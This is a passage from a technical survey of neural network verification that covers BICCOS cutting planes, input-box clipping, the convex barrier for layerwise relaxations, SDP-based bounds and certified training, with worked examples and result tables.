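Constraints can also combine. If a1 + a2 ≤ 1 and a1 ≤ a2, adding them gives 2a1 ≤ 1. Since a1 is either 0 or 1, it must be 0.

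#### Searching several trees

A constraint that is useless in the tree it came from can help in another tree that splits different neurons first. BICCOS begins by briefly searching several trees that share their constraints, then continues with only the tree it expanded most often.

In the example, one tree might split the first neuron while another splits the second. Refuting the inactive case in the second tree gives a2 ≥ 1. Both neurons are then active in the first tree's active case, so y1 + y2 = 2x1 ≤ 2. This completes the proof without another split in the first tree.

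BICCOS also examines the cases with the fewest splits first, because they produce the shortest constraints. Zhang and colleagues instead prioritised cases that are close to being proved.

The original GCP-CROWN formula doesn't account for 0-or-1 variables that a split has already fixed, and using it with these constraints could give incorrect results. BICCOS extends the formula to handle them.

### Which parts of BICCOS help

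*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on the same hardware as BICCOS, allowing 200 seconds per image on the seven SDP-FO networks. The table gives the percentage of properties verified. "Inferred cuts" means strengthened constraints from one search tree. The automatic version selects whether to add a search of several trees, solver cuts, or both.

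| Network or benchmark | No cuts | Solver cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts, several trees | Automatic | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
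| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Inferred cuts beat plain splitting in every row. On the MNIST network, they certified every image that the attack had failed to break. Solver cuts did better on oval22, the new sample from oval21, where they verified 25 of 30 properties and inferred cuts verified 22. The automatic version verified 26, so the two kinds of cut seem to complement each other.

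Searching several trees helped little. It raised the result in two rows, lowered it in four and left four unchanged. According to the paper's text, this search raised CNN-B-Adv to 54.5%, but the paper's table lists 52.5% for that version and 54.5% for the automatic one, which can also use solver cuts. On the SDP-FO networks, half a percentage point is a single image, so many of these differences are too small to mean much.

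The number of cases usually fell as well. On the CIFAR CNN-A-Adv network, the average was 63,810 without cuts, 28,559 with solver cuts, 18,614 with inferred cuts and 9,903 with the automatic version. On CNN-A-Mix-4, however, it rose from 1,566 without cuts to 26,609 with inferred cuts. Each average includes only the properties that the method verified, so a method that verifies more of the hard ones can have a higher average even if no individual search takes longer.

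The same selection affects the reported times, because the averages leave out the searches that failed. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 95 images in an average of 6.4 seconds, and the automatic version of BICCOS verified 109 in an average of 17.8, nearly three times as long. If both methods spent the full 200 seconds on every undecided image that the attack hadn't broken, the totals would be about 7,600 seconds for β-CROWN and 6,100 for BICCOS. BICCOS would then have verified 14 more images in about a fifth less total time.

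BICCOS slows down verification on some easy problems. Searching several trees adds about 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening adds about 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems that need a few hundred rounds of branch and bound. With a short time limit, the verifier may run out of time before the cuts help.

A separate test checked whether BICCOS's cuts are strong in themselves or just benefit from fast GPU code. The baseline was Venus2, a verifier that gives its own cuts to a MIP solver and also splits on ReLU states. Solving a single MIP with BICCOS's cuts, without that extra splitting, was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks tested, but BICCOS first had to run branch and bound to find those cuts.

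### Networks too large for solver cuts

The last two rows of the table cover networks for the image datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with up to 31.6 million parameters. CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program for these networks within 200 seconds, so it supplied no cuts and GCP-CROWN did about as well as β-CROWN.

BICCOS found an average of about 130 cuts per property on each benchmark. The cuts raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 125 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on Tiny ImageNet, out of 200 each. The average time also fell on both. But 43 CIFAR-100 properties and 17 Tiny ImageNet properties were neither verified by BICCOS nor falsified by the attack.

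These gains are small compared with the differences between verifiers. PyRAT, another tool in the 2024 competition, verified 67 and 48 properties on the two benchmarks. β-CROWN verified 52 and 87 more without cuts, although it ran on different hardware. On networks of this size, most of the lead over PyRAT therefore came from parts of the verifier other than the cuts.

### Using constraints to shrink a case

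*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, offers a compromise by using bounds already computed to shrink the input box. Unlike a cut, which needs a multiplier in every later pass, a smaller box needs none, so later passes take no more computation than before.

To see how this works inside a case, take the two-neuron example with the first neuron active. Bound propagation gives

y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + 1.5x1 + 0.5x2.

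A counterexample must have y1 + y2 ≥ 2.5, so it must satisfy 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 ≥ 1.5. Since x1 and x2 are both at most 1, x1 must be at least 2/3 and x2 at least 0, which leaves a box with one-twelfth of the original area. Over this box, the second neuron's pre-activation lies between −1/3 and 1, and redrawing its triangle for that range lowers the upper bound on y1 + y2 from 3 to 2.25. This is below 2.5, so the case contains no counterexample, and the second neuron does not need to be split.

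But a box can't represent every constraint. For example, the restriction x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes half of the square [−1, 1]² but doesn't shrink the box, because each input can still take any value from −1 to 1. The more precise version of *Clip-and-Verify* avoids some of this loss by using the constraints directly to tighten the bounds of selected neurons, but this takes longer.

The more precise version saved time on only one of the two competition benchmarks described earlier. It made each case about 20 times slower there, but reduced the number of cases enough to lower the total time. On the other benchmark, it made each case about 3.6 times slower, and the total time rose even though there were fewer cases.

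### What the competitions show

α,β-CROWN won the verification competition in 2021, before it supported general cuts. It won again in 2022 with GCP-CROWN and in 2024 with BICCOS, and it was also the 2026 winner.

The competition ranks whole tools, so these wins don't show how much the cuts contributed. The controlled comparisons are better evidence. In most of them, cuts helped when the verifier could find the cuts quickly and continue splitting.

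## Can enough linear constraints close the gap?

For a network with one hidden layer, some finite set of linear constraints always closes the gap. In deeper networks, a gap can remain if each constraint covers only one layer, even when the constraints on every layer are as tight as possible.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the margin is a linear function of the layer's outputs. Every point in the convex hull of the reachable set is a weighted average of reachable points, so the margin there is a weighted average of reachable margins and can't be below the smallest of them. Minimising the margin over the hull therefore gives the true worst margin. The allowed inputs form a box and the layer is piecewise linear, so finitely many linear inequalities describe the hull.

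The number of linear inequalities needed to close the gap may be very large. Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find the needed inequalities for every network.

### A two-layer network that defeats perfect layerwise constraints

Take a single input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons:

v1 = ReLU(x),  v2 = ReLU(−x).

A second layer computes the absolute value of v1 − v2 from two more ReLUs:

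w1 = ReLU(v1 − v2),  w2 = ReLU(v2 − v1).

The network returns w1 + w2 − (v1 + v2), which is |v1 − v2| − (v1 + v2). For every x, v1 − v2 equals x and v1 + v2 equals |x|, so the output is always 0.

At most one of v1 and v2 can be positive, so the reachable pairs form an L, with one arm from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Its convex hull is the filled triangle with those three corners. The triangle contains (½, ½), the average of the pairs at x = 1 and x = −1. At this point v1 − v2 = 0, so the second layer correctly returns w1 = w2 = 0, and the output is −1.

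Better constraints on either layer can't remove this error. Every convex relaxation of the first layer must allow (½, ½), because it is an average of reachable points. The second layer's constraints must then hold at (½, ½), where its true output is 0. With separate triangles, the relaxed output ranges from −1 to 1. Perfect constraints on each layer shrink this range to between −1 and 0, so the upper bound becomes exact but the lower bound stays at −1.

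A constraint that takes both layers into account repairs the bound:

w1 + w2 ≥ v1 + v2.

The constraint holds because (w1, w2) always equals (v1, v2). Both pairs are (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when x is negative. With this constraint, the lower bound is 0. To prove the constraint, a verifier has to use the fact that v1 and v2 are never both positive, which the hull of the first layer does not capture.

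### The universal convex barrier

Mao and colleagues prove that this failure is general. The tightest layerwise relaxation computes the exact convex hull of each layer over the set that the previous layers' constraints allow. For any input polytope with more than one point and any number T, they construct a ReLU network on which this relaxation's bound is wrong by at least T. In the example, multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 lowers the bound to −100, while the true output stays at 0.

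The proof uses the fact that a sound constraint on a later layer must hold for every point the earlier constraints allow, so it can't remove any of those points. If we split the network into two parts, the layerwise bound is therefore at most the minimum of the second part over the convex hull of the first part's outputs. The bound falls below the true minimum whenever the second part takes a lower value somewhere in that hull than at any reachable point.

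Scaling up a network's weights can make the error large, but it usually widens the network's true range as well. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove that the relaxed range can be any number of times wider than the true range.

Constraints that span several layers, but not all of them, have the same problem. Suppose a verifier can compute the exact hull of any run of consecutive layers that covers at most 90% of the network. The example has 5 layers, counting each matrix multiplication and each set of ReLUs as a separate layer. We can insert 55 identity layers between (v1, v2) and the rest of the network, for a total of 60. No run of 54 layers then includes both the ReLUs that produce v1 and v2 and those that produce w1 and w2, so the lower bound is still −1.

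The same padding works for any fraction below 100%. A relaxation that computes the hull of all the layers together is exact, but computing it is at least as hard as verifying the network. Mao and colleagues conclude that the single-neuron barrier is one case of a universal convex barrier. They extend the result to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and formalise their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

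This is a worst-case result. The padded network is not hard in itself, because a verifier could delete the layers that do nothing. The theorem shows that no fixed fraction of the layers is enough for every network, but it doesn't establish how large the error is on trained networks. It also doesn't apply to cuts that can involve any layers, such as the ones GCP-CROWN takes from a MIP solver. A finite set of such cuts could make the bound exact on any given network, but finding them is hard.

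### Rewriting the network

A layerwise relaxation can become exact if we replace the network with a different one that computes the same function. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of the output f. Mao and colleagues append two ReLUs that clip the output to this range:

g = m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − M).

Clipping doesn't change f on real inputs, because f already lies between m and M. The difference between the two ReLUs is between 0 and M − m for every value of f, including the impossible values that the relaxation allows. Both limits are linear inequalities, so they also hold throughout the layer's convex hull, and the relaxed output stays within the true range.

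The triangle relaxation is not enough here because it bounds the two ReLUs separately. If m = M = 0, the clipping step computes ReLU(f) − ReLU(f), which is always 0. But if the relaxation lets f range over [−1, 1], each ReLU's relaxed output can be anything from 0 to ½ at f = 0, so their difference can be anything from −½ to ½.

This is not useful for verification, because building the clipping step requires the exact bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The theorem is about which functions a network can represent, and it implies that for every continuous piecewise linear function and every input polytope, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact layerwise bounds.

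For some functions, a suitable network is easy to build without knowing the answer. The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes the larger of two inputs, and relating its one unstable neuron to all of the layer's pre-activations was already enough for an exact bound. Repeating this step gives the largest of d inputs, by comparing x1 with x2, then the larger of those with x3, and so on. The bound stays exact at every step because the maximum so far doesn't depend on the inputs still to come.

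### Partitioning the input

The other remedy is to split the input set into convex pieces. If every layer's reachable set is convex on each piece, taking its convex hull adds no points, so the layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece. The worst bound over all the pieces is then exact. In the two-layer example, the pieces [−1, 0] and [0, 1] are enough, because each produces only one arm of the L.

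Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest layerwise relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and it can need far fewer. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, guaranteeing an exact bound takes 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases with a single-neuron relaxation (512 for ten inputs) but only one with the layerwise relaxation.

The comparison depends partly on when a case counts as finished. Mao and colleagues count a case as finished under a single-neuron relaxation only when no unstable neuron remains, but under the layerwise relaxation as soon as every reachable set is convex. A practical verifier stops when it has proved the property, which often happens much earlier. The exact convex hull of a wide layer also takes too long to compute.

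They suggest using efficient multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound. MN-BaB already does this, but it never certified more images than β-CROWN in the comparison described earlier. The theoretical reduction in cases has therefore not yet produced a clear practical advantage.

### Which functions can a relaxation analyse exactly?

The two-layer example computes the constant 0, which a network without ReLUs could also compute, so its loose bound comes from how the network computes the function, not from the function itself. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which functions have a finite ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every input box. The table combines their results with the theorem on rewriting. All the functions are continuous and piecewise linear, and "monotone" means that as an input rises,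 the output either never falls or never rises.

| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs, convex and monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Exact hull of each layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a given input set |

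The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows why interval arithmetic fails on some convex functions. On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately by 1, so its upper bound on the sum is 2. The triangles' upper edges are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. In general, each triangle's upper edge meets its ReLU at both ends of the input interval. For a convex function that is a sum of ReLUs with positive weights, the weighted sum of these edges therefore equals the function at both ends. A convex function has its maximum over an interval at one of the ends, so the triangles give that maximum exactly.

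The triangle relaxation also allows more ways to build the network. A convex function with n linear pieces has n − 1 kinks, and the ReLU at each kink can rise to the left or to the right. The triangle bounds are exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, which is 1,024 networks for a function with 11 pieces. Baader and colleagues show that only one network of this form gives exact bounds if the verifier always uses the lower line y ≥ 0.

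One hidden layer can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of a single input, so the exact hull of that layer can handle all such functions.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails on max(x1, x2), as its loose bound for x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) showed. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite network fixes this, however many neurons or layers it has:

1. Zoom in on a point with x1 = x2 until every ReLU in the network either keeps its state nearby or switches exactly on the line x1 = x2. Such a point exists because a finite network has finitely many linear pieces.
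2. Merge the ReLUs that switch on this line, layer by layer, until only one remains. Each step keeps the function the same and makes the triangle bounds no looser.
3. The result must be x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), whose bound is too loose on a square around the point. The original network's bound can't be better.

But this rules out only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error tolerance, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range. Even the interval relaxation, the loosest in the table, can therefore come arbitrarily close to exact bounds on a network built for it.

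### Round input sets

An ℓ2 ball contains every input within a given Euclidean distance of the original, and no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. The smallest box around a ball of radius ε in n dimensions has corners √n·ε from the centre. That is 28 times the radius for an MNIST image with 784 pixels, and about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values.

Bound propagation can handle the ℓ₂ ball exactly at the input, where the minimum of a·x + c is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₂. At the ReLUs, however, α-CROWN draws each neuron's lines between that neuron's own pre-activation bounds l and u, so the lines have to be valid for every combination of pre-activations in the box these bounds form, including the corners.

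In the two-neuron network with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, suppose that the allowed inputs form the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. The pre-activations then fill the disc z1² + z2² ≤ 2, and each ranges from −√2 to √2. The triangles give

y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.41,

but the true maximum is 2. To use the disc itself, start from y = z/2 + |z|/2. For any λ > 0, |z|/2 is at most λz²/2 + 1/(8λ). Adding this up for the two neurons and using z1² + z2² ≤ 2 gives

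y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + λ + 1/(4λ).

As with the multipliers for cuts, every positive λ gives a sound bound. The bound is 2.25 at λ = 1 and exactly 2 at λ = ½.

The benefit grows with the width of the layer. If each of n pre-activations ranges from −R to R, the sum of their absolute values can reach nR in the full box, but only √n·R in the ball of radius R inside it.

### From SDP-CROWN to affine images

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of loose bounds. Geometric loss occurs when the verifier replaces the set of possible pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss occurs when the verifier's linear bounds on the ReLUs are not the best ones for that simpler set. α-CROWN uses a box as the simpler set, and its best slopes give the exact minimum over that box, so all of its looseness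 is geometric.

SDP-CROWN (2025) reduces geometric loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid. It uses a multiplier for the ellipsoid, just as λ was used above. The formula comes from semidefinite programming, which can use quadratic inequalities such as z1² + z2² ≤ 2, but SDP-CROWN inserts it into the usual backward pass and needs no semidefinite solver while it runs.

SDP-CROWN works less well when the ellipsoid is tilted. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually rotates and stretches an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses the result in a new ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. If two neurons have nearly the same weights, their pre-activations fill a thin sliver along the diagonal. The enclosing ellipse is almost as wide across the diagonal as along it, so it includes many pairs of values that can't occur. SDP-CROWN also takes its slopes from α-CROWN and adjusts only the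 offset to fit the ellipsoid. This causes functional loss when the ellipsoid isn't centred at zero.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN addresses both problems. It keeps the tilted set, which is all values Wx + b for x in the previous ellipsoid, alongside the box and the axis-aligned ellipsoid. For an ℓ2 ball, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly, but any errors from earlier layers carry over into later ones. The method also optimises the slopes freely, together with the multipliers.

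The tilted set requires computing an extra number, σ, which must be at least the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the weights and the multipliers. The bound gets looser as σ grows. Finding the best σ and multipliers together would mean solving a large semidefinite program at every step. SDP-CROWN estimates σ quickly from only the largest multiplier and the most that the weight matrix can stretch a vector. For each row of the matrix, the new method adds the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries to the diagonal entry. It then sets σ to the largest total, which is never less than the largest eigenvalue. The method can also rescale the rows and columns to lower σ.

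This calculation is fast for convolutional layers, where most entries of the matrix are zero. With 3 × 3 filters, each input interacts only with inputs in the surrounding 5 × 5 window.

### Certified accuracy on round sets

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five networks trained without limiting how strongly the output can react to the input. The table gives the percentage of images certified, with the average seconds per image in brackets. A radius of 32/255 lets one colour value change by 32 steps, or all 3,072 change by about 0.6 of a step each. β-CROWN and the branch-and-bound version of the new method had up to 150 seconds per image. The last column gives accuracy under PGD.

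| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3 (2.3) | 29.5 (108.8) | 42 (8.4) | 69 (10.1) | 86.5 (26.7) | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small, attack training | 0.25 | 0 (2.5) | 2.5 (147.5) | 33 (7.8) | 90.5 (4.4) | 96.5 (7.0) | 98.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5 (2.3) | 24 (104.6) | 34.5 (7.4) | 51.5 (21.1) | 61.5 (40.3) | 75.5 |
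| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 (2.5) | 12.5 (122.2) | 9 (8.0) | 39.5 (24.6) | 49 (49.1) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 (2.5) | 12.5 (117.8) | 14.5 (7.3) | 37.5 (20.9) | 42 (43.0) | 53 |

Without splitting, the new method certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the best earlier verifier on each network. Branch and bound raised the gains to between 27 and 63.5 points. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the new method took about three times as long as SDP-CROWN but was still several times faster than β-CROWN.

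Linear cuts helped little on these problems. BICCOS certified one percentage point more than β-CROWN on each of the five networks. Chiu and colleagues excluded GCP-CROWN because its cut generator cannot produce proper cuts for ℓ2 balls. When the input set is round, describing its shape more accurately helps much more than adding linear constraints on the box.

They also tested nine Lipschitz-regularised networks, whose training limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given distance. The gains over SDP-CROWN were smaller on these networks, from 2 to 11.5 points. Both methods used the same ball for the pre-activations, so the improvement came from better linear bounds rather than a better shape. On one MNIST network, multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors, with no relaxation of the ReLUs, certified 77.5% of images, while β-CROWN certified 16.5%.

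Even on the five networks in the table, the method used the tilted set only in the first layer. In a separate test on average margins, free slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, and adding the tilted set tightened them further. In theory the method can also handle boxes, but these experiments cover only ℓ2 balls, so they don't show whether it would beat linear cuts on the ℓ∞ problems most verifiers target.

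### Semidefinite relaxations of the whole network

A full semidefinite relaxation collects the products of all pairs of variables in one matrix instead of propagating bounds layer by layer. With these products, it can state the ReLU exactly as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. It is a relaxation because it also allows matrices that no single set of variables could produce, as long as they have no negative eigenvalues. In the two-neuron example with the original box, it gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is tighter than the triangles' bound of 3 and proves a threshold of 2.5, but it is still above the true maximum of 2.

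*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) derives conditions under which DeepSDP, a semidefinite relaxation, leaves no gap. The conditions cover only networks with one hidden layer. When the input set is a box, the paper derives them by reducing the problem to single neurons, which requires a diagonal weight matrix, so that no two neurons share an input.

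A doubly non-negative relaxation adds the requirement that the product of two non-negative quantities is never negative. In the two-neuron example at x1 = 1, let n1 = y1 − z1. Neither n1 nor z1 = 1 + x2 can be negative there, so the relaxation requires n1·z1 ≥ 0. But the ReLU condition y1·n1 = 0 makes n1·z1 equal to −n1², so n1 must be 0 and y1 takes its true value.

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to solve the doubly non-negative relaxation. A stricter version, called a completely positive program, is convex and exact for ReLU networks of any depth, so convexity alone doesn't prevent an exact answer. However, even checking whether a matrix satisfies the program's conditions is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation is the simplest tractable approximation to it.

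The faster method, also called (DNN)², replaces the large matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. On 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, (DNN)² matched the exact MIP solution in 95% of cases. The other tests varied the width of the hidden layer or stacked layers of four neurons. Across these tests, the relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and (DNN)² found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.

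These networks are thousands of times smaller than the ones that bound propagation can handle. In a scaling test, a standard solver for the doubly non-negative relaxation ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. (DNN)² scaled much better, but it can stop at a local optimum, which doesn't give a sound bound. The current version confirms that it has found the global optimum by solving another semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original, so the complete procedure doesn't scale yet.

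## Do tighter relaxations help when training a network to be certifiable?

The methods so far tighten the bounds on an already trained network. Certified training instead changes the weights so that the network is easier to bound. In many experiments, training with the loosest relaxation has produced the most certifiable networks, even though a tighter relaxation estimates the worst margin better and so ought to work better for training too.

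### Interval bounds as a training loss

Ordinary training of a classifier lowers the cross-entropy loss. For an input of class t, this is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠t} exp(−m_j)),

where m_j is the margin over class j. The loss is small when every margin is large and positive. Training for robustness should use the smallest margins over the box of allowed inputs, but computing them is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the margins at an input found by an attack, so its loss may be too low. Certified training uses lower bounds from a relaxation, so its loss may be too high.

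The simplest choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), which is interval arithmetic applied layer by layer. If the intervals entering a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the pre-activation intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the input intervals for the next layer. The pass takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

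In the two-neuron example with margin 2.5 − y1 − y2, the true worst margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The triangles give a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97, and the intervals give a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70. Training on the interval loss therefore strongly pushes the weights to change even though the network is already robust, and this can reduce its accuracy on unaltered images.

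### Tighter relaxations, worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to one network with ordinary training and plotted certified accuracy against the radius, from 0 to 0.07. The tightness score is the area under this curve, which would be 7 if every image were certified at every radius. The other columns give percentages of test images at a radius of 0.3, for networks trained and certified with the same relaxation.

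| Relaxation | Tightness on a fixed network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1 | 87.9 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5 | 87.0 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 70.2 |

hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps stable neurons and matrix multiplications exact. CROWN-IBP uses intervals to get l and u for the hidden neurons, then runs one CROWN pass from the output.

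A better verifier could not reverse the result for CROWN. The network trained with CROWN withstood PGD on only 84.3% of images, less than the 86.8% that interval bounds certified on the network trained with IBP.

The pattern also held on other datasets. IBP did best on five of six combinations of dataset and network, and CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 points on the sixth. But some of the differences may be due to chance. On a fully connected MNIST network, IBP's reported 74.0% is the best of ten random seeds, which averaged 70.7%. CROWN-IBP reached 70.5% on that network.

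At a smaller radius of 0.1 on the same fully connected network, DeepZ certified 92.5% and CROWN 91.6%, both above IBP's 89.5%, so the paradox appears mainly at large radii.

Tightness also depends on the network. On the IBP-trained convolutional network, intervals certified 86.8% of images, while CROWN certified 46.7%. (The paper's table appears to swap its CROWN and DeepZ columns, and the 46.7% corrects for that.) CROWN can be looser than intervals because its lower bound y ≥ z allows negative outputs, whereas the interval for a ReLU never goes below 0.

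### Discontinuity and sensitivity

hBox is at least as tight as IBP on every network. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore reach at least as high a certified accuracy. In practice it reached a lower one, so Jovanović and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the loss. They blame two properties.

The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. A simplified version of their example has one neuron, y = ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1. CROWN's smallest-area rule picks the lower line y ≥ 0 when w ≤ 0 and y ≥ x + w when w is positive. Its lower bound on y is therefore 0 for w ≤ 0 but w − 1 for w between 0 and 1. Raising w from −0.01 to 0.01 drops the bound from 0 to −0.99, although the true minimum stays at 0. The jump does not show up in the gradient on either side.

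hBox has jumps where a neuron becomes stable and its interval gives way to an exact line. IBP and DeepZ have none.

The second property, sensitivity, describes how complicated the bound can become as a function of the weights. Suppose we move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient. Under IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), and later layers multiply and add such ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. Their degree can reach 2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is one less than the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons, this limit is 18 million. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

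To test for jumps during training, Jovanović and colleagues evaluated the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction. They counted a jump wherever the change between two neighbouring points was more than about ten times the changes just before and after it. The hBox loss had many jumps early in training and fewer once the neurons became stable, while the CROWN loss continued to have them. For sensitivity, they calculated the degree with the formula, using the number of layers with unstable neurons. The degree was high during training, but this doesn't measure how much harm that does.

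A more direct experiment deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. Another widened the intervals by an amount that jumped between zero and that fixed amount, which made it tighter but discontinuous. When the fixed amount was 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. The discontinuous version certified 78.3% with few jumps, 68.0% with a hundred times as many, and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, which is no better than always answering the same digit. A tighter relaxation can therefore help despite a few jumps, but too many make training fail.

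Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair existing relaxations. Removing one fault often made another worse, and no modified relaxation beat IBP.

### Training the network to suit the relaxation

Zhu and colleagues keep a fairly tight relaxation and add two penalties that push the network towards weights for which it is exact. Both use the input where the relaxed margin is smallest:

- The first penalty, d, is the network's real margin at that input minus the relaxed margin.
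- The second, r, compares the real pre-activations with the points where the relaxation is exact. If the bound uses a neuron's upper edge, these points are l and u. If it uses the lower line, the point is 0. The penalty is the average distance to the nearest such point over all unstable neurons.

The training loss is the cross-entropy of the relaxed margins plus λd + γr, summed over the rival classes. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed margin is worst at x1 = 1, where the real margin is 0.5 and the relaxed one is −0.5, so d = 1. At x2 = 0, both pre-activations are 1, and the nearest exact point is 2, so r is also 1.

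The table lists standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second, both converted from error rates. The first four rows use Fast-Lin, which is equivalent to DeepZ. The last two start with CROWN-IBP and then switch to IBP. In these, only the second penalty is used, during the CROWN-IBP stage.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional | 98.81 / 95.53 | 98.91 / 96.35 |
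| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 × 100 | 66.84 / 38.61 | 73.90 / 43.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large convolutional | 70.58 / 54.22 | 70.24 / 54.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large convolutional | 40.27 / 25.96 | 40.18 / 26.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Extra-large convolutional | 98.12 / 92.99 | 98.24 / 93.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Extra-large convolutional | 45.98 / 33.06 | 46.22 / 33.36 |

On the 2 × 100 network, accuracy under PGD also rose, from 50.6% to 55.7%, so the network became more robust as well as easier to certify. Most of the other gains are under one percentage point. In repeated runs on ten small MNIST networks, the second penalty raised the average certified accuracy of nine. The average gain across all ten was about 0.4 points, which is often less than the variation between runs.

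Which method did better also depended on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Fast-Lin training with the penalties certified more than the 50.0% that IBP reached on a larger network. At 8/255, IBP reached 32.0% and Fast-Lin was well behind.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) change the optimisation by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by Gaussian noise. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original doesn't grow too fast. Too little noise leaves the local minima in place, and too much flattens the loss.

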